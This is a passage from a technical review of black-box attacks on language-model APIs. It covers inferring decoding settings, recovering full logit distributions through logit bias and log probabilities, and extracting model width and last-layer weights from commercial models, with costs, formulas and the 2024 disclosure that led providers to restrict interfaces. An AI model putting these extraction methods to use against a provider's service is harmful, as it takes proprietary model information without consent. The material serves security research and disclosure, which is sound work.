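Naseh and colleagues also include the beam size among the things that text alone can reveal, but this is doubtful. Their method ranks tokens by the model's own probabilities, and a service with beam search gives the same answer every time, so repeated queries can't supply the ranking. Text alone does give a lower bound, because the number of different first tokens across requested lengths can't exceed the beam size. In their example "The ship was lost, and the", the continuations began with "crew", "ship" or "rest",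 which shows that the beam size was at least three. The true size was nine.

Ippolito and colleagues studied how to find $k$ with few queries. Suppose a prompt asks for random capital letters and only 10 of the 26 ever appear. If the model gives all 26 similar probabilities, the decoding algorithm must have removed the other 16. If all permitted tokens are equally likely, $2k \ln k$ queries reveal every one of them with probability at least $1 - 1/k$. For $k = 40$, that is 295 queries. If the rarest permitted token is up to $c$ times less likely than under a uniform distribution, the number rises to $2ck \ln(ck)$, or about 1,150 for $c = 3$.

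Prompts that produce uniform distributions were hard to write because models followed accidental patterns in the examples. For instance, a list of random digits ending in 2, 4, 6 made 8 by far the most likely continuation. The researchers settled on lists of random nouns and adverbs. They sampled both prompts in batches of 100, up to 3,200 samples each, and stopped when the two counts agreed and every token had appeared at least twice. If the counts never agreed, the researchers averaged them.

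They also estimated nucleus thresholds, using prompts that end just before a month or a day in March. For each prompt, they counted the distinct answers in 3,000 samples, then added up that many of the largest probabilities from a reference model. The table shows the results for both settings, each tested on 100 systems per model with random values. GPT-3 has no results for $k$ because its API didn't offer top-k.

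| Model under test | Exact $k$ | $k$ within 5 | Threshold within 0.05, GPT-2 Base as reference | Threshold within 0.05, Davinci as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base | 28% | 76% | 93% | 8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 44% | 80% | 82% | 7% |
| BLOOM-3B | 0% | 71% | 77% | 7% |
| Pythia-2.7B | 22% | 81% | 88% | 7% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | – | – | 23% | 51% |

Finding $k$ required no reference model, and at least 71% of the estimates for each model were within 5 of the true value, which ranged from 1 to 500. The estimates were most reliable below 300. The paper also gives average errors of 0.9 to 2.3, but overestimates and underestimates may have cancelled out in these figures. They can't be average distances from the true $k$, because the figure for GPT-2 Base is 1.3, and 24% of that model's estimates were off by at least 6, which alone would make the average distance more than 1.4.

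The threshold estimates did need a reference, and the last two columns show how much worse they get when the reference is mismatched. Davinci did only moderately well even as its own reference, possibly because the researchers had to estimate its distribution from samples, whereas they could compute GPT-2's exactly.

When Ippolito and colleagues repeatedly asked ChatGPT for the roll of a twenty-sided die, it gave only 14 of the 20 numbers. In 115 rolls, the number of samples they report for this prompt, a fair die would miss any particular number only 0.3% of the time, so chance doesn't explain the six missing numbers. But without a reference for comparison, the count can't show whether the decoding algorithm removed those numbers or the model itself gave them low probabilities. The researchers point out that language models favour certain numbers even where they shouldn't.

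### Sampling in place of log probabilities

For some purposes, an outsider needs only the final distribution. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) presents a test of whether a particular model wrote a given text. The test averages the surprise of each token under the model, meaning its negative log probability, over the text. It then compares this average with the model's average entropy, which is the surprise to expect if the model had written the text. A small difference suggests that the model wrote it.

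If an API doesn't return log probabilities, an outsider can estimate each token's probability by sending the preceding text many times and counting the share of samples that match the token. With enough samples, this provably gives error guarantees similar to those with exact probabilities. But the number of samples used in the proof grows at least with the square of the vocabulary size. For a 32,000-token vocabulary, a 200-token text and a 1% chance of sampling failure, it is more than 20 billion per position.

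Far fewer were often enough in practice. Radvand and colleagues simulated black-box access with open models so they could compare the sampled results with exact ones. The table shows, for some of their settings, the share of machine-written texts that the test caught while wrongly flagging at most 1% of human texts.

| Text and model | $m = 10$ | $m = 100$ | $m = 1{,}000$ | Exact probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
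| Stories, Llama 3 (8B) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Stories, GPT-NeoX Erebus (20B) | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| News, Qwen (32B) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| News, GPT-NeoX Erebus (20B) | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Wikipedia, Llama 3 (8B) | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Wikipedia, Qwen (32B) | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.52 |

Ten samples per position were enough for stories by Llama 3, but 1,000 were still far too few for Wikipedia text. Radvand and colleagues explain that human and machine writing are more alike in short factual passages, so small errors in the estimated probabilities matter more. Sampling error isn't the only obstacle on Wikipedia text, since the test caught only 52% of Qwen's texts even with exact probabilities. Each position also needs its own samples, so checking one 200-token text at $m = 1{,}000$ takes 200,000 queries.

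The samples also reflect the service's decoding settings, which may differ from those used to generate the text under test. Suppose the four-token model wrote a text at temperature 1, but the service now runs it at 0.5. The text's average surprise under the sampled distribution would be 1.35, while that distribution's entropy would be only 0.82. Someone running the test could then conclude that another author wrote the text, even though it came from the same model.

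## How can the whole distribution be rebuilt from a few returned log probabilities?

An interface that returns inner log probabilities with the text gives exact values, up to rounding, from a single query, whereas counting answers only gives estimates of the final distribution. For the four-token model, a list of the top two would contain −0.693 and −1.386, so A has a probability of 0.50 and B has 0.25. Because all the probabilities add up to 1, C and D must have a combined probability of 0.25, and neither can be more probable than B.

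The returned list doesn't show how the remaining tokens divide the leftover probability. In 2023, OpenAI's interface returned at most five tokens from a vocabulary of about 100,000. If those five had a combined probability of 0.9, the other 99,995 would share 0.1, an average of about one in a million each.

*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, uses a longer list of log probabilities to infer the number format of a model's logits. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, every number between 16 and 32 is a multiple of 0.125, so the gaps between logits in that range are too. Each log probability is its logit minus a constant shared by all tokens, so the method looks for a shift that turns every returned value back into a number the format can represent. With 20 values from one call, it reliably told four formats apart. Zhang and colleagues found 32-bit logits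 in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0, and BF16 logits in the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

In 2023 and early 2024, some interfaces that returned log probabilities also accepted a logit bias, so outsiders could get the values missing from the list as well.

### Pushing a token into the list

Developers use a logit bias to influence a model's output, for example to stop it from using a certain word. OpenAI accepted biases between −100 and 100 on up to 300 tokens per request. A large positive bias pushes even a very improbable token into the returned list.

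Suppose that the interface returns two tokens and the outsider wants to know about D. A bias of 5 raises D's exponential from 1 to 148.4, and the sum over the vocabulary from 10 to 157.4. D now heads the list with a log probability of −0.059, and A follows with −3.449. Neither is an inner value, because the bias has changed the sum that the softmax divides by. As in the temperature formula, the sum cancels when the outsider subtracts one value from the other. If $R$ is the reference token (here A), $i$ the biased token, $B$ the bias and $y$ the returned values, then

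$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B$$

For A and D, this is −3.449 + 0.059 + 5 = 1.61, which is the true gap between their logits. An unbiased query has already given A's log probability as −0.693, so D's is −0.693 − 1.61 = −2.30, a probability of 0.10. (Carlini and colleagues print the identity with a minus sign before the bias, which contradicts their own definitions.)

The reference token takes up one place in each list. With five places, each query gives four new logits, so recovering the complete internal distribution for one prompt takes 25,000 queries if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens.

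Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same method independently. They write its cost as $v/(k-1)$ queries, for a vocabulary of $v$ tokens and a list of $k$. They also give a version that needs only $v/k$ queries because it does without the reference token. With one biased token, the biased probability is

$$e^{y_i} = \frac{p_i e^B}{1 - p_i + p_i e^B}$$

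and solving for the inner probability gives

$$p_i = \frac{1}{e^{B-y_i} - e^B + 1}$$

For D, the denominator is 157.4 − 148.4 + 1 = 10, so the probability is again 0.10. However, the formula is sensitive to rounding because it subtracts two large, nearly equal numbers. At a bias of 20, D's returned value would be −0.00000002. An interface that rounds to six decimals would return 0, and the formula would then give D a probability of 1. The reference-token method avoids this problem because it uses the difference between D's value and A's. A's value is −18.391, so rounding D's value to 0 barely changes the difference.

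Carlini and colleagues also ran into this instability. Their own method without a reference token should have needed 0.2 queries per logit with a list of five, but it needed 0.64 because they had to repeat queries with different biases. It was also less precise than the method it was meant to improve.

A provider can restrict the interface much further without stopping the recovery. Carlini and colleagues consider one that returns only the top token's log probability and allows only two biases, 0 and −1. D can never reach the top of such a list. But lowering D's logit by 1 cuts its exponential from 1 to 0.368, which reduces the sum from 10 to 9.368 and raises A's probability from 0.500 to 0.534. The size of that rise gives D's probability:

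$$p_i = \frac{1 - e^{\,y_R - y'_R}}{1 - 1/e}$$

where $y_R$ and $y'_R$ are A's log probabilities before and after the change. For a one-in-a-million token, A's log probability would change by only 0.0000006, so this method is imprecise for rare tokens.

Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's interface could return different values for the same query, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. They assumed a small number $n$ of copies and left two tokens unbiased in every query. For a given copy, the difference between those two tokens' log probabilities stays the same whatever biases the other tokens receive, so it identifies which copy answered. This raises the average number of queries to $nv/(k-2)$, or about 133,000 for $n = 4$ copies, a list of $k = 5$ tokens and a vocabulary of $v = 100{,}000$.

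### Recovery without any log probabilities

If an interface accepts a logit bias but returns only text, an outsider can find the logits by trial and error. *Language Model Inversion* describes the basic method. The outsider sets the temperature to 0, so that the service always emits the token with the highest logit, and then looks for the smallest bias that makes it emit a chosen token instead. That bias equals the difference between the highest logit and the chosen token's logit.

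In the four-token example, D is 1.609 below A. With a bias of 2, D wins, so the distance is between 0 and 2. The outsider then tries the middle of the range each time:

| Bias on D | Winner | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 to 2 |
| 1.5 | A | 1.5 to 2 |
| 1.75 | D | 1.5 to 1.75 |
| 1.625 | D | 1.5 to 1.625 |
| 1.5625 | A | 1.5625 to 1.625 |

Each query halves the range. Narrowing it from 100 to one millionth takes 27 queries per token, or about 2.7 million queries for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Finlayson and colleagues give 800,000 for this case, but that figure is based on a base-10 logarithm, and halving requires base 2.

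With the search, rare tokens are no harder to measure than common ones. If the top token has a probability of 0.5, the log probability of a one-in-a-million token is about 13 lower, well within a bias limit of 100. With sampling, it would take about three million queries to be fairly sure of seeing that token once. *Language Model Inversion* compared the two methods on a local copy of Llama 2 behind a simulated interface. It judged the recovered probabilities by how well they could be used to reconstruct hidden prompts, and found that the search produced useful probabilities in fewer queries than sampling did.

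A logit bias also lets an outsider find the scale of the logits, which text alone doesn't reveal. A model with doubled logits at twice the temperature generates text with the same probabilities as the original, but at temperature 0 its token D needs a bias of 3.22 rather than 1.61 to be chosen. The outsider can also find an unknown temperature $T$ fixed by the provider, provided the service adds the bias before it applies the temperature. A bias of $b$ on D then multiplies the odds of D against A by $e^{b/T}$, so the outsider can count how often each token appears with and without the bias and calculate $T$ from the change.

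Carlini and colleagues reduced the cost of the search by biasing many tokens at once. If token $k$ wins, its biased logit must be at least as high as that of every other token, so one answer gives a whole set of inequalities:

$$z_k + b_k \ge z_j + b_j \quad \text{for all } j$$

After each answer, the method computes the range of values each logit can take under all the inequalities so far, and uses those ranges to choose the next biases. Basing the biases on the middle of each range is inefficient, because the tokens with the widest ranges are returned most of the time. An improved version sets the biases so that the tokens have more equal chances of being returned, which makes each answer more informative.

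The table shows what Carlini and colleagues measured for each method. Precision is the average number of bits on which the recovered and true logits agree.

| Returned log probabilities | Method | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | Reference token, four new tokens per query | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Top 5 | No reference token, five per query | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Top 1 | Bias of −1 on one token | 6.1 | 1.0 |
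| None | Binary search, one token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| None | Many tokens at once, middle of each range | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| None | Many tokens at once, balanced biases | 18.0 | 3.7 |

With the top five log probabilities, recovery is almost exact, with 23 bits of precision, or about one part in eight million. Without log probabilities, recovery takes roughly fifteen times as many queries but still gives 18 bits, or one part in 260,000. That is far more precise than the top-1 method, which uses a log probability but relies on measuring a tiny change in it.

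The search has little room to use fewer queries. One answer can distinguish at most as many cases as there are candidate tokens, so 300 candidates give at most about 8 bits of information. Carlini and colleagues derive a lower bound from this, assuming the logits are spread evenly over a range of 100. For 18 bits of precision, the bound is 3.0 queries per logit, and their method used 3.7. Real logits aren't spread evenly, so a method that exploited their usual pattern might need fewer queries.

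### The softmax bottleneck

An outsider who has collected enough complete distributions from a model can rebuild new ones from just a few log probabilities, and can also recover part of the model itself. Both are possible because of the shape of the matrix $W$ in the last layer. The hidden state has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens, so most combinations of logits can never occur. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

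Suppose a model has four tokens and a hidden state with only two entries, $a$ and $b$, and $W$ gives the tokens the logits $a$, $b$, $a+b$ and $2a-b$. One prompt produces the hidden state (3, 1), which gives the logits 3, 1, 4 and 5. Another produces (1, 2), which gives 1, 2, 3 and 0. For a third prompt, the outsider measures only the first two logits and finds that both are 2. The only weighted sum of the earlier outputs that fits is 0.4 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. The outsider can now calculate the other two logits without knowing $W$ or the hidden state. They are 0.4 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4 and 0.4 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 2.

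Finlayson and colleagues estimate that for a model with a width of 4,096 and a list of five, this shortcut would reduce the number of queries for each new distribution from 20,000 to about 800. The outsider first has to collect 4,096 complete distributions, which Finlayson and colleagues estimate would cost $410 to $512 for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo if its answers don't vary. Others could then reuse that collection. The shortcut also helps when an interface returns no log probabilities, because binary search on 4,096 tokens takes about 110,000 queries, compared with 2.7 million for the full vocabulary.

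The example used true logits, but an outsider knows them only up to a constant that can differ between prompts. Subtracting each output's average logit from all of its logits removes the constant. The centered logits are still a fixed matrix times the hidden state, so this step adds no new directions.

### From singular values to the last layer

Counting the independent directions in a set of outputs gives the model's width, but rounding errors make every new output look slightly independent of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore use singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix $Q$ of collected outputs into independent directions and gives each a size, its singular value:

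$$Q = U \Sigma V^\top$$

Directions that come from the model have much larger singular values than those that come from rounding, so the outsider sorts the values and looks for the steepest drop. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model, the drop came at 2,047, one less than its width of 2,048. Carlini and colleagues attribute the missing direction to the model's normalisation step, which rescales the hidden state just before the last layer.

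In tests on six open models, the estimated width was off by at most one for five of them, including LLaMA 65B, whose width is 8,192. For GPT-2 Small, the method found 757 instead of 768, because the model's hidden states use only 757 directions at its default precision. The other 11 appear at higher precision, but with very small singular values. So the method measures how many directions a model uses in practice, which can be fewer than its design provides.

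The same decomposition gives the last layer, but only multiplied by an unknown matrix. In the four-token example, the two complete outputs equal $W$ times a 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the two hidden states. The outsider knows the product but not the hidden states. For a real model, $U\Sigma$ equals $W G$, where $G$ is an unknown square matrix as wide as the hidden state. More queries can't fully determine $G$, because Carlini and colleagues prove that a different last layer, with matching changes in the earlier layers, can produce exactly the same outputs.

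To check the extraction, the researchers found the $G$ that best aligned the extracted weights with the true ones, then measured the remaining error. It was between 0.00003 and 0.0006 for the open models, compared with about 0.02 for randomly initialised weights. An outsider attacking a closed model couldn't do this check, because it requires the true weights.

### Results on OpenAI's models

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues used the reference-token method to find the widths of five models that were available on 1 January 2024. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct.

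| OpenAI model | Width found | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Extracting the last layers of ada and babbage cost under $20 in total, with errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007 after alignment. For the other three models, the researchers found only the width, to protect the weights. (According to one sentence in the paper, the layer extraction worked on all five models, but the results table marks it as not attempted for these three.) Finding the width is cheaper because it doesn't require the whole vocabulary; any set of tokens larger than the width is enough.

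OpenAI asked one research team not to publish the widths of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models. Finlayson and colleagues had no such agreement and published an estimate for a slightly later version. In February 2024, they collected nearly 6,000 next-token distributions from it and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. Since widths are traditionally powers of two, they guessed 4,096. They attributed the difference to corrupted outputs, which can only add directions, and about 500 such outputs would be enough to explain it.

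The upper limit of roughly 4,650 is better supported than the guess of 4,096. Several models in this literature have widths that aren't powers of two, including OpenAI's own babbage-002 (1,536) and two of the LLaMA models (5,120 and 6,656). A width of 4,608, which is nine times 512, would match the measured drop without any corrupted outputs. Finlayson and colleagues also suggest that the model uses about 7 billion parameters for each token, because most known models with a width of 4,096 are about that size. That estimate depends on the width guess being right. They add that the full model could be much larger if it activates only some of its parameters at a time.

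This does not produce a working copy of a model, because the layers before the last one are still missing. Those layers are not linear, and Carlini and colleagues say that even a single non-linear step breaks the method, so it probably can't be extended to them.

### What changed in March 2024

Carlini and colleagues thought of the method in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial interfaces. They notified the affected companies in December. Google changed its interface after the usual 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies restricted requests that combine a logit bias with log probabilities. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

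OpenAI's users noticed the change within days. In a thread on its developer forum, *Logit_bias does not work now*, one user reported that a bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer affected the returned log probabilities. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a user found the same and reported that the list could now contain 20 tokens instead of five. After this change, biasing D would still make the model emit D, but the list would still show the values for A and B. The reference-token method therefore stops working, but the slower searches that use only the chosen token still work wherever an interface accepts a bias.

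Such searches can reveal more than the researchers assumed in 2024. All the methods above leave the shared constant in the logits unknown, because in exact arithmetic it affects neither the probabilities nor the winning token. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows that rounding can expose it. Standard 32-bit numbers are spaced about 0.0000019 apart just below 32 and twice as far apart just above it. In the paper's example, two tokens have logits of 30 and 28, and the outsider adds 2 to the first and about 4.0000014 to the second. The excess of 0.0000014 is less than half the spacing above 32, so both sums round to exactly 32 and the tokens tie. If every logit is 0.125 lower, the probabilities are the same, but both sums fall below 32, where the spacing is fine enough that the excess isn't rounded away, and the second token wins.

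With a series of such comparisons, Chen and Gong recover both logits exactly in at most 52 queries, assuming 32-bit arithmetic and stable logits within a known range. The method worked on all 128 test inputs for a small Qwen model on each of three widely used serving programs, including vLLM. The exact logits matter for copying the last layer because they contain a component that probabilities can't reveal, but they add no information about the inner distribution.

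### How much of this the decoding attack needs

Naseh and colleagues' temperature formula needs the internal probabilities of only two tokens. A single query that returns the top two tokens' log probabilities provides both without any logit bias, so the March 2024 changes did not prevent this use.

Estimating a nucleus threshold that is applied after a temperature takes more information, because the outsider has to rescale the whole distribution. A short list is still often enough when the temperature is below 1. At temperature 0.5, the rescaling squares each probability and divides it by the sum of all the squares. Suppose a list of 20 tokens ends with a probability of 0.001 and leaves 0.05 for the unlisted tokens. No unlisted token can exceed 0.001, so together they add at most 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005 to the sum. If the top token has a probability of 0.3, it alone adds 0.09, so the outsider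 can ignore the unlisted tokens.

At temperature 2, the rescaling takes the square root of each probability, and the same list is nearly useless. If 100,000 unlisted tokens share the 0.05 evenly, their square roots add up to about 71, while those of the 20 listed tokens can't add up to more than 4.4. If only 50 unlisted tokens share it evenly, their total is about 1.6. The list is the same in both cases, so at high temperatures the outsider needs the rest of the distribution.

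## Which services return log probabilities in 2026, and what do these still reveal?

In 2026, how much of the distribution an outsider can read depends mainly on whether the model is a reasoning model, which writes out working text, usually hidden by the service, before it answers. OpenAI and Google, the two companies that restricted logit bias in 2024, now do not return log probabilities for many reasoning models, though their reference pages still describe lists of up to 20 tokens.

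### What OpenAI and Google return

As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat interface, lists an option to return log probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. It also lists a logit bias between −100 and 100, but warns that support varies by model. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove log probabilities, temperature and nucleus sampling from their requests to GPT-6 models unless they set the reasoning level to "none". GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model, and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have the "none" setting, so they never return log probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have it.

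As for earlier models, a user of OpenAI's forum wrote in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* that no reasoning model had returned log probabilities since the first, o1-preview. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, shows that this changed with GPT-5.1, which returned the log probability of each token it emitted, as did GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4. When a tester also requested alternative tokens, GPT-5.1 returned up to five, but the other three failed when asked for two or more. A user later got a list of 20 from GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. The failed requests returned a generic server error rather than the message OpenAI uses for requests it doesn't allow, so the short lists look more like a fault than a policy.

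Google introduced the feature later and withdrew it sooner. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for developers. A user later reported, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, that requests to two Gemini 3 preview models had started failing that day. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug or a decision. A reply, apparently from Google staff, said that the models were working as intended and that 3.X models no longer return log probabilities. Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July 2026, so the exchange took place on or after that date. In September 2026, Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API* still described lists of 1 to 20 candidates without mentioning the exception for 3.X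 models.

J_Kvt could still get log probabilities from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, although another user had reported a refusal from the same model in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*. Since 18 September 2026, Google has limited the 2.5 models in its Gemini API to existing users.

| Models | Log probabilities returned | Logit bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | Unclear |
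| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off; the general limit is 20 | Unclear |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | With reasoning off, the emitted token; longer lists unreliable in users' tests | Unclear |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Up to 20 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.X | None | No |
| Gemini 2.5 | Up to 20, for existing users | No |

The entries for logit bias are unclear because OpenAI's GPT-6 guide doesn't list it among the settings to remove. In August 2025, Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, listed it as unsupported for reasoning models. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user who tested gpt-5-chat-latest, a GPT-5 variant that doesn't reason, reported that it accepted a logit bias but not requests for log probabilities. That combination still permits the slow binary search for logits. OpenAI announced that it would shut down this model on 23 July 2026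 and the main versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027.

Research papers disagree about what services normally return. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that most commercial providers now return one log probability per emitted token and don't offer logit bias. This matches what users found with GPT-5.2, but GPT-4.1 returned 20 values to the researchers who studied numerical precision, and GPT-6 Astra returns none. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which aims to prove that a suspicious service runs a stolen model, assumes that the service returns a list of top tokens. It concedes that this kind of check becomes infeasible if the service returns only text.

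For an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights), whoever runs the server decides whether to return log probabilities. According to a forum answer in *Add scores output from TGI*, Hugging Face's serving program TGI can return the log probability of each emitted token and of several alternatives, but doesn't normally return all the logits. If the operator switches on another option, it also returns log probabilities for the tokens of the prompt. This would be the most revealing setting, because an outsider interested in token D could put D at the end of the prompt and read its log probability without waiting for the model to emit it.

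### One value per token

An interface that returns only the emitted token's log probability still reveals the log probabilities of the top two tokens, because repeated sampling soon produces both. Suppose the four-token model runs at temperature 0.5 and the interface returns inner values. About 72% of answers start with A and return −0.693, and about 18% start with B and return −1.386. Seeing both takes six queries on average. The chance that B has not appeared after $n$ queries is $0.819^n$, which falls below 1% at $n = 24$.

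The outsider now knows that, up to rounding, A has an inner probability of 0.50 and B of 0.25. The other tokens share the remaining 0.25, so none of them can be more probable than B, and A and B must be the top two. If A and C had appeared first instead, the remaining 0.35 could still include a token more probable than C. The temperature formula works with any two tokens that have different probabilities, so they don't need to be the top two.

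The restriction therefore adds almost no work for the outsider. Estimating the temperature already takes thousands of repeated queries to measure how often each token appears, and those same answers include the exact inner values. In 10,000 answers, even D, with a final probability of 0.029, would appear about 290 times. OpenAI also lets developers request up to 128 answers at once, where the model supports it.

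Very low temperatures are the exception. At temperature 0.1, it takes about 3,000 queries to have a 95% chance of seeing B, whereas a list of the two most likely tokens would show it in one query.

OpenAI's interface also returns the placeholder −9999 instead of a log probability when the emitted token is not among the 20 most likely. An outsider can therefore learn at most 20 log probabilities at any position, however many times they repeat the query. Without the placeholder, they could use a large logit bias to force the model to emit any token, and the interface would return that token's unbiased log probability.

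### Before or after decoding

A returned log probability is useful for finding the temperature only if the service computed it before applying the temperature, as the serving program vLLM does by default. Ellis and colleagues assume values computed after the temperature. OpenAI's reference page calls the value the token's log probability without specifying whether it is computed before or after the temperature. One Google Cloud reference defines it as the logarithm of the probability of a token "appearing in the output". Taken literally, that is the final probability, after the temperature is applied, but the wording may just be loose.

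The table shows what each convention would return for the four-token model at temperature 0.5 followed by top-k sampling with $k = 3$.

| Token | Share of answers | Value computed before decoding | Value computed after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.746 | −0.693 | −0.293 |
| B | 0.187 | −1.386 | −1.679 |
| C | 0.067 | −1.897 | −2.700 |
| Sum of the probabilities | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

An outsider can tell whether a service returns inner probabilities by comparing the returned values with how often each answer appears. A log probability of −0.693 means a probability of 0.50, but A comes up 74.6% of the time, so the value must be an inner probability and the temperature formula applies. The three tokens that ever appear have a combined inner probability of 0.90, so the service must have removed tokens with a combined probability of 0.10.

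With the values in the last column, the formula gives 1 whatever the real temperature is. These values give the same information as counting answers, only more precisely, so they can't reveal the temperature either.

If the values match the shares, the service may be returning final values, or it may be returning inner values while using temperature 1 and no cut-off. Users who can set the temperature can find out which by changing it once. At temperature 2, final values for A and B would be 0.347 apart, while inner values would stay 0.693 apart. Users who know the temperature can also convert one gap into the other, since 0.347 × 2 ≈ 0.693.

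Users are losing control over sampling settings as well as access to log probabilities. OpenAI's GPT-6 models accept a temperature only with reasoning off, and Google deprecated the temperature, top-k and nucleus settings for its Gemini API in July 2026. But a fixed setting isn't necessarily secret. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user who requested a temperature of 0.1 from the reasoning model gpt-5-nano got an error message stating that the model supports only the default of 1. A user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* claims that OpenAI had also fixed the nucleus threshold at 0.98 for some models, and that any other value used to produce an error. If so, the cut-off raised the remaining tokens' probabilities by at most about 2%.

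### Hidden reasoning

A reasoning model computes the first token of its visible answer from the prompt and the hidden working text together. This text is itself sampled, so it differs from run to run, and so does the inner distribution at the start of the answer. If $r$ stands for the hidden text, the probability that the answer starts with token $x$ is an average over all the texts the model might have written:

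$$P(x \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_r P(r \mid \text{prompt}) \, P(x \mid \text{prompt}, r)$$

Counting answers estimates the left-hand side. A returned log probability describes a single term on the right.

Suppose a model writes one of two reasoning texts before answering A or B. It writes the first in 75% of runs, after which its internal probabilities are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. It writes the second in the other 25%, after which those probabilities are reversed. At temperature 0.5, the model answers A 94.1% of the time after the first text and 5.9% of the time after the second, so A makes up 72.1% of all answers.

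If an interface returned one value per emitted token, an outsider who averaged those values would now get the wrong probabilities. A usually appears after the first text, where its inner probability is 0.8, so its values average 0.79. B usually appears after the second text, and its values average 0.71. These averages can't both be right, because they add up to 1.5. Complete lists from every run would avoid this bias and give averages of 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B. Even then, the temperature formula would return a temperature of 0.65 instead of 0.5, because applying the temperature to each distribution and then averaging gives a different result from averaging first.

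In this example, the outsider could correct the estimate by grouping the answers by the text they came from. Every A with a value of 0.8 and every B with 0.2 must come from the first text. Among those answers, A is 16 times as common as B, and ln 4 / ln 16 gives the correct 0.5. Real working texts are often hundreds of tokens long and hardly ever repeat, so the answers could not be grouped this way. The maximum-likelihood method for estimating temperature could in principle handle this, but it requires the logits of the whole vocabulary in every run.

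The visible answer may also contain less uncertainty than the working that leads to it. Lu and colleagues compared the two in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solving school mathematics problems. Tokens in the working had a wider range of plausible alternatives, and the working varied more between repeated runs. However, the study used only correctly solved problems, so repeated final answers to one problem were bound to be much the same. If the pattern holds more widely, a service that hides the working hides the part of the output that reveals most about the model's token probabilities.

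Where OpenAI allows it, switching reasoning off makes log probabilities available again. They describe how the model continues the prompt without reasoning first. A product built on the same model may run with reasoning on, and its internal token probabilities could then be quite different.

### What one value reveals about the architecture

Returned log probabilities can also reveal facts about the model itself. The 2024 methods found a model's width by counting the independent directions in its logits, which required a logit bias. Ellis and colleagues' NightVision method uses only the emitted token's log probability.

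When each answer includes only one log probability, a prompt reveals values only for the tokens that happen to come up, and these differ between prompts. NightVision looks for a common set of tokens that appear at least once under every prompt. The resulting table of prompts and tokens has no gaps, so the earlier kind of analysis can be applied to it. The table needs at least as many tokens as the model's width, which may be several thousand. To get that many, Ellis and colleagues use temperature 2 and search for strings of unusual characters that spread the probability over many possible next tokens. Dividing every logit by 2 doesn't change the number of independent directions, so the higher temperature doesn't harm the analysis.

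The number of samples is large even in an ideal case. If all $|V|$ tokens are equally likely, a token has a chance of about $1 - e^{-N/|V|}$ of appearing in $N$ answers to one prompt. With $D$ prompts, the expected size of the common set is

$$|V| \left(1 - e^{-N/|V|}\right)^{D}$$

Ellis and colleagues prove a bound on the number of answers an outsider needs. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096, queried with 4,096 prompts, the bound is about 717,000 answers per prompt for 99% confidence, or 2.9 billion in total. Real distributions are less even than this calculation assumes, and the researchers report needing more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters. If tokens cost $1 per million, that would come to more than $200,000. Carlini and colleagues, who could use a logit bias, paid at most $800 per model.

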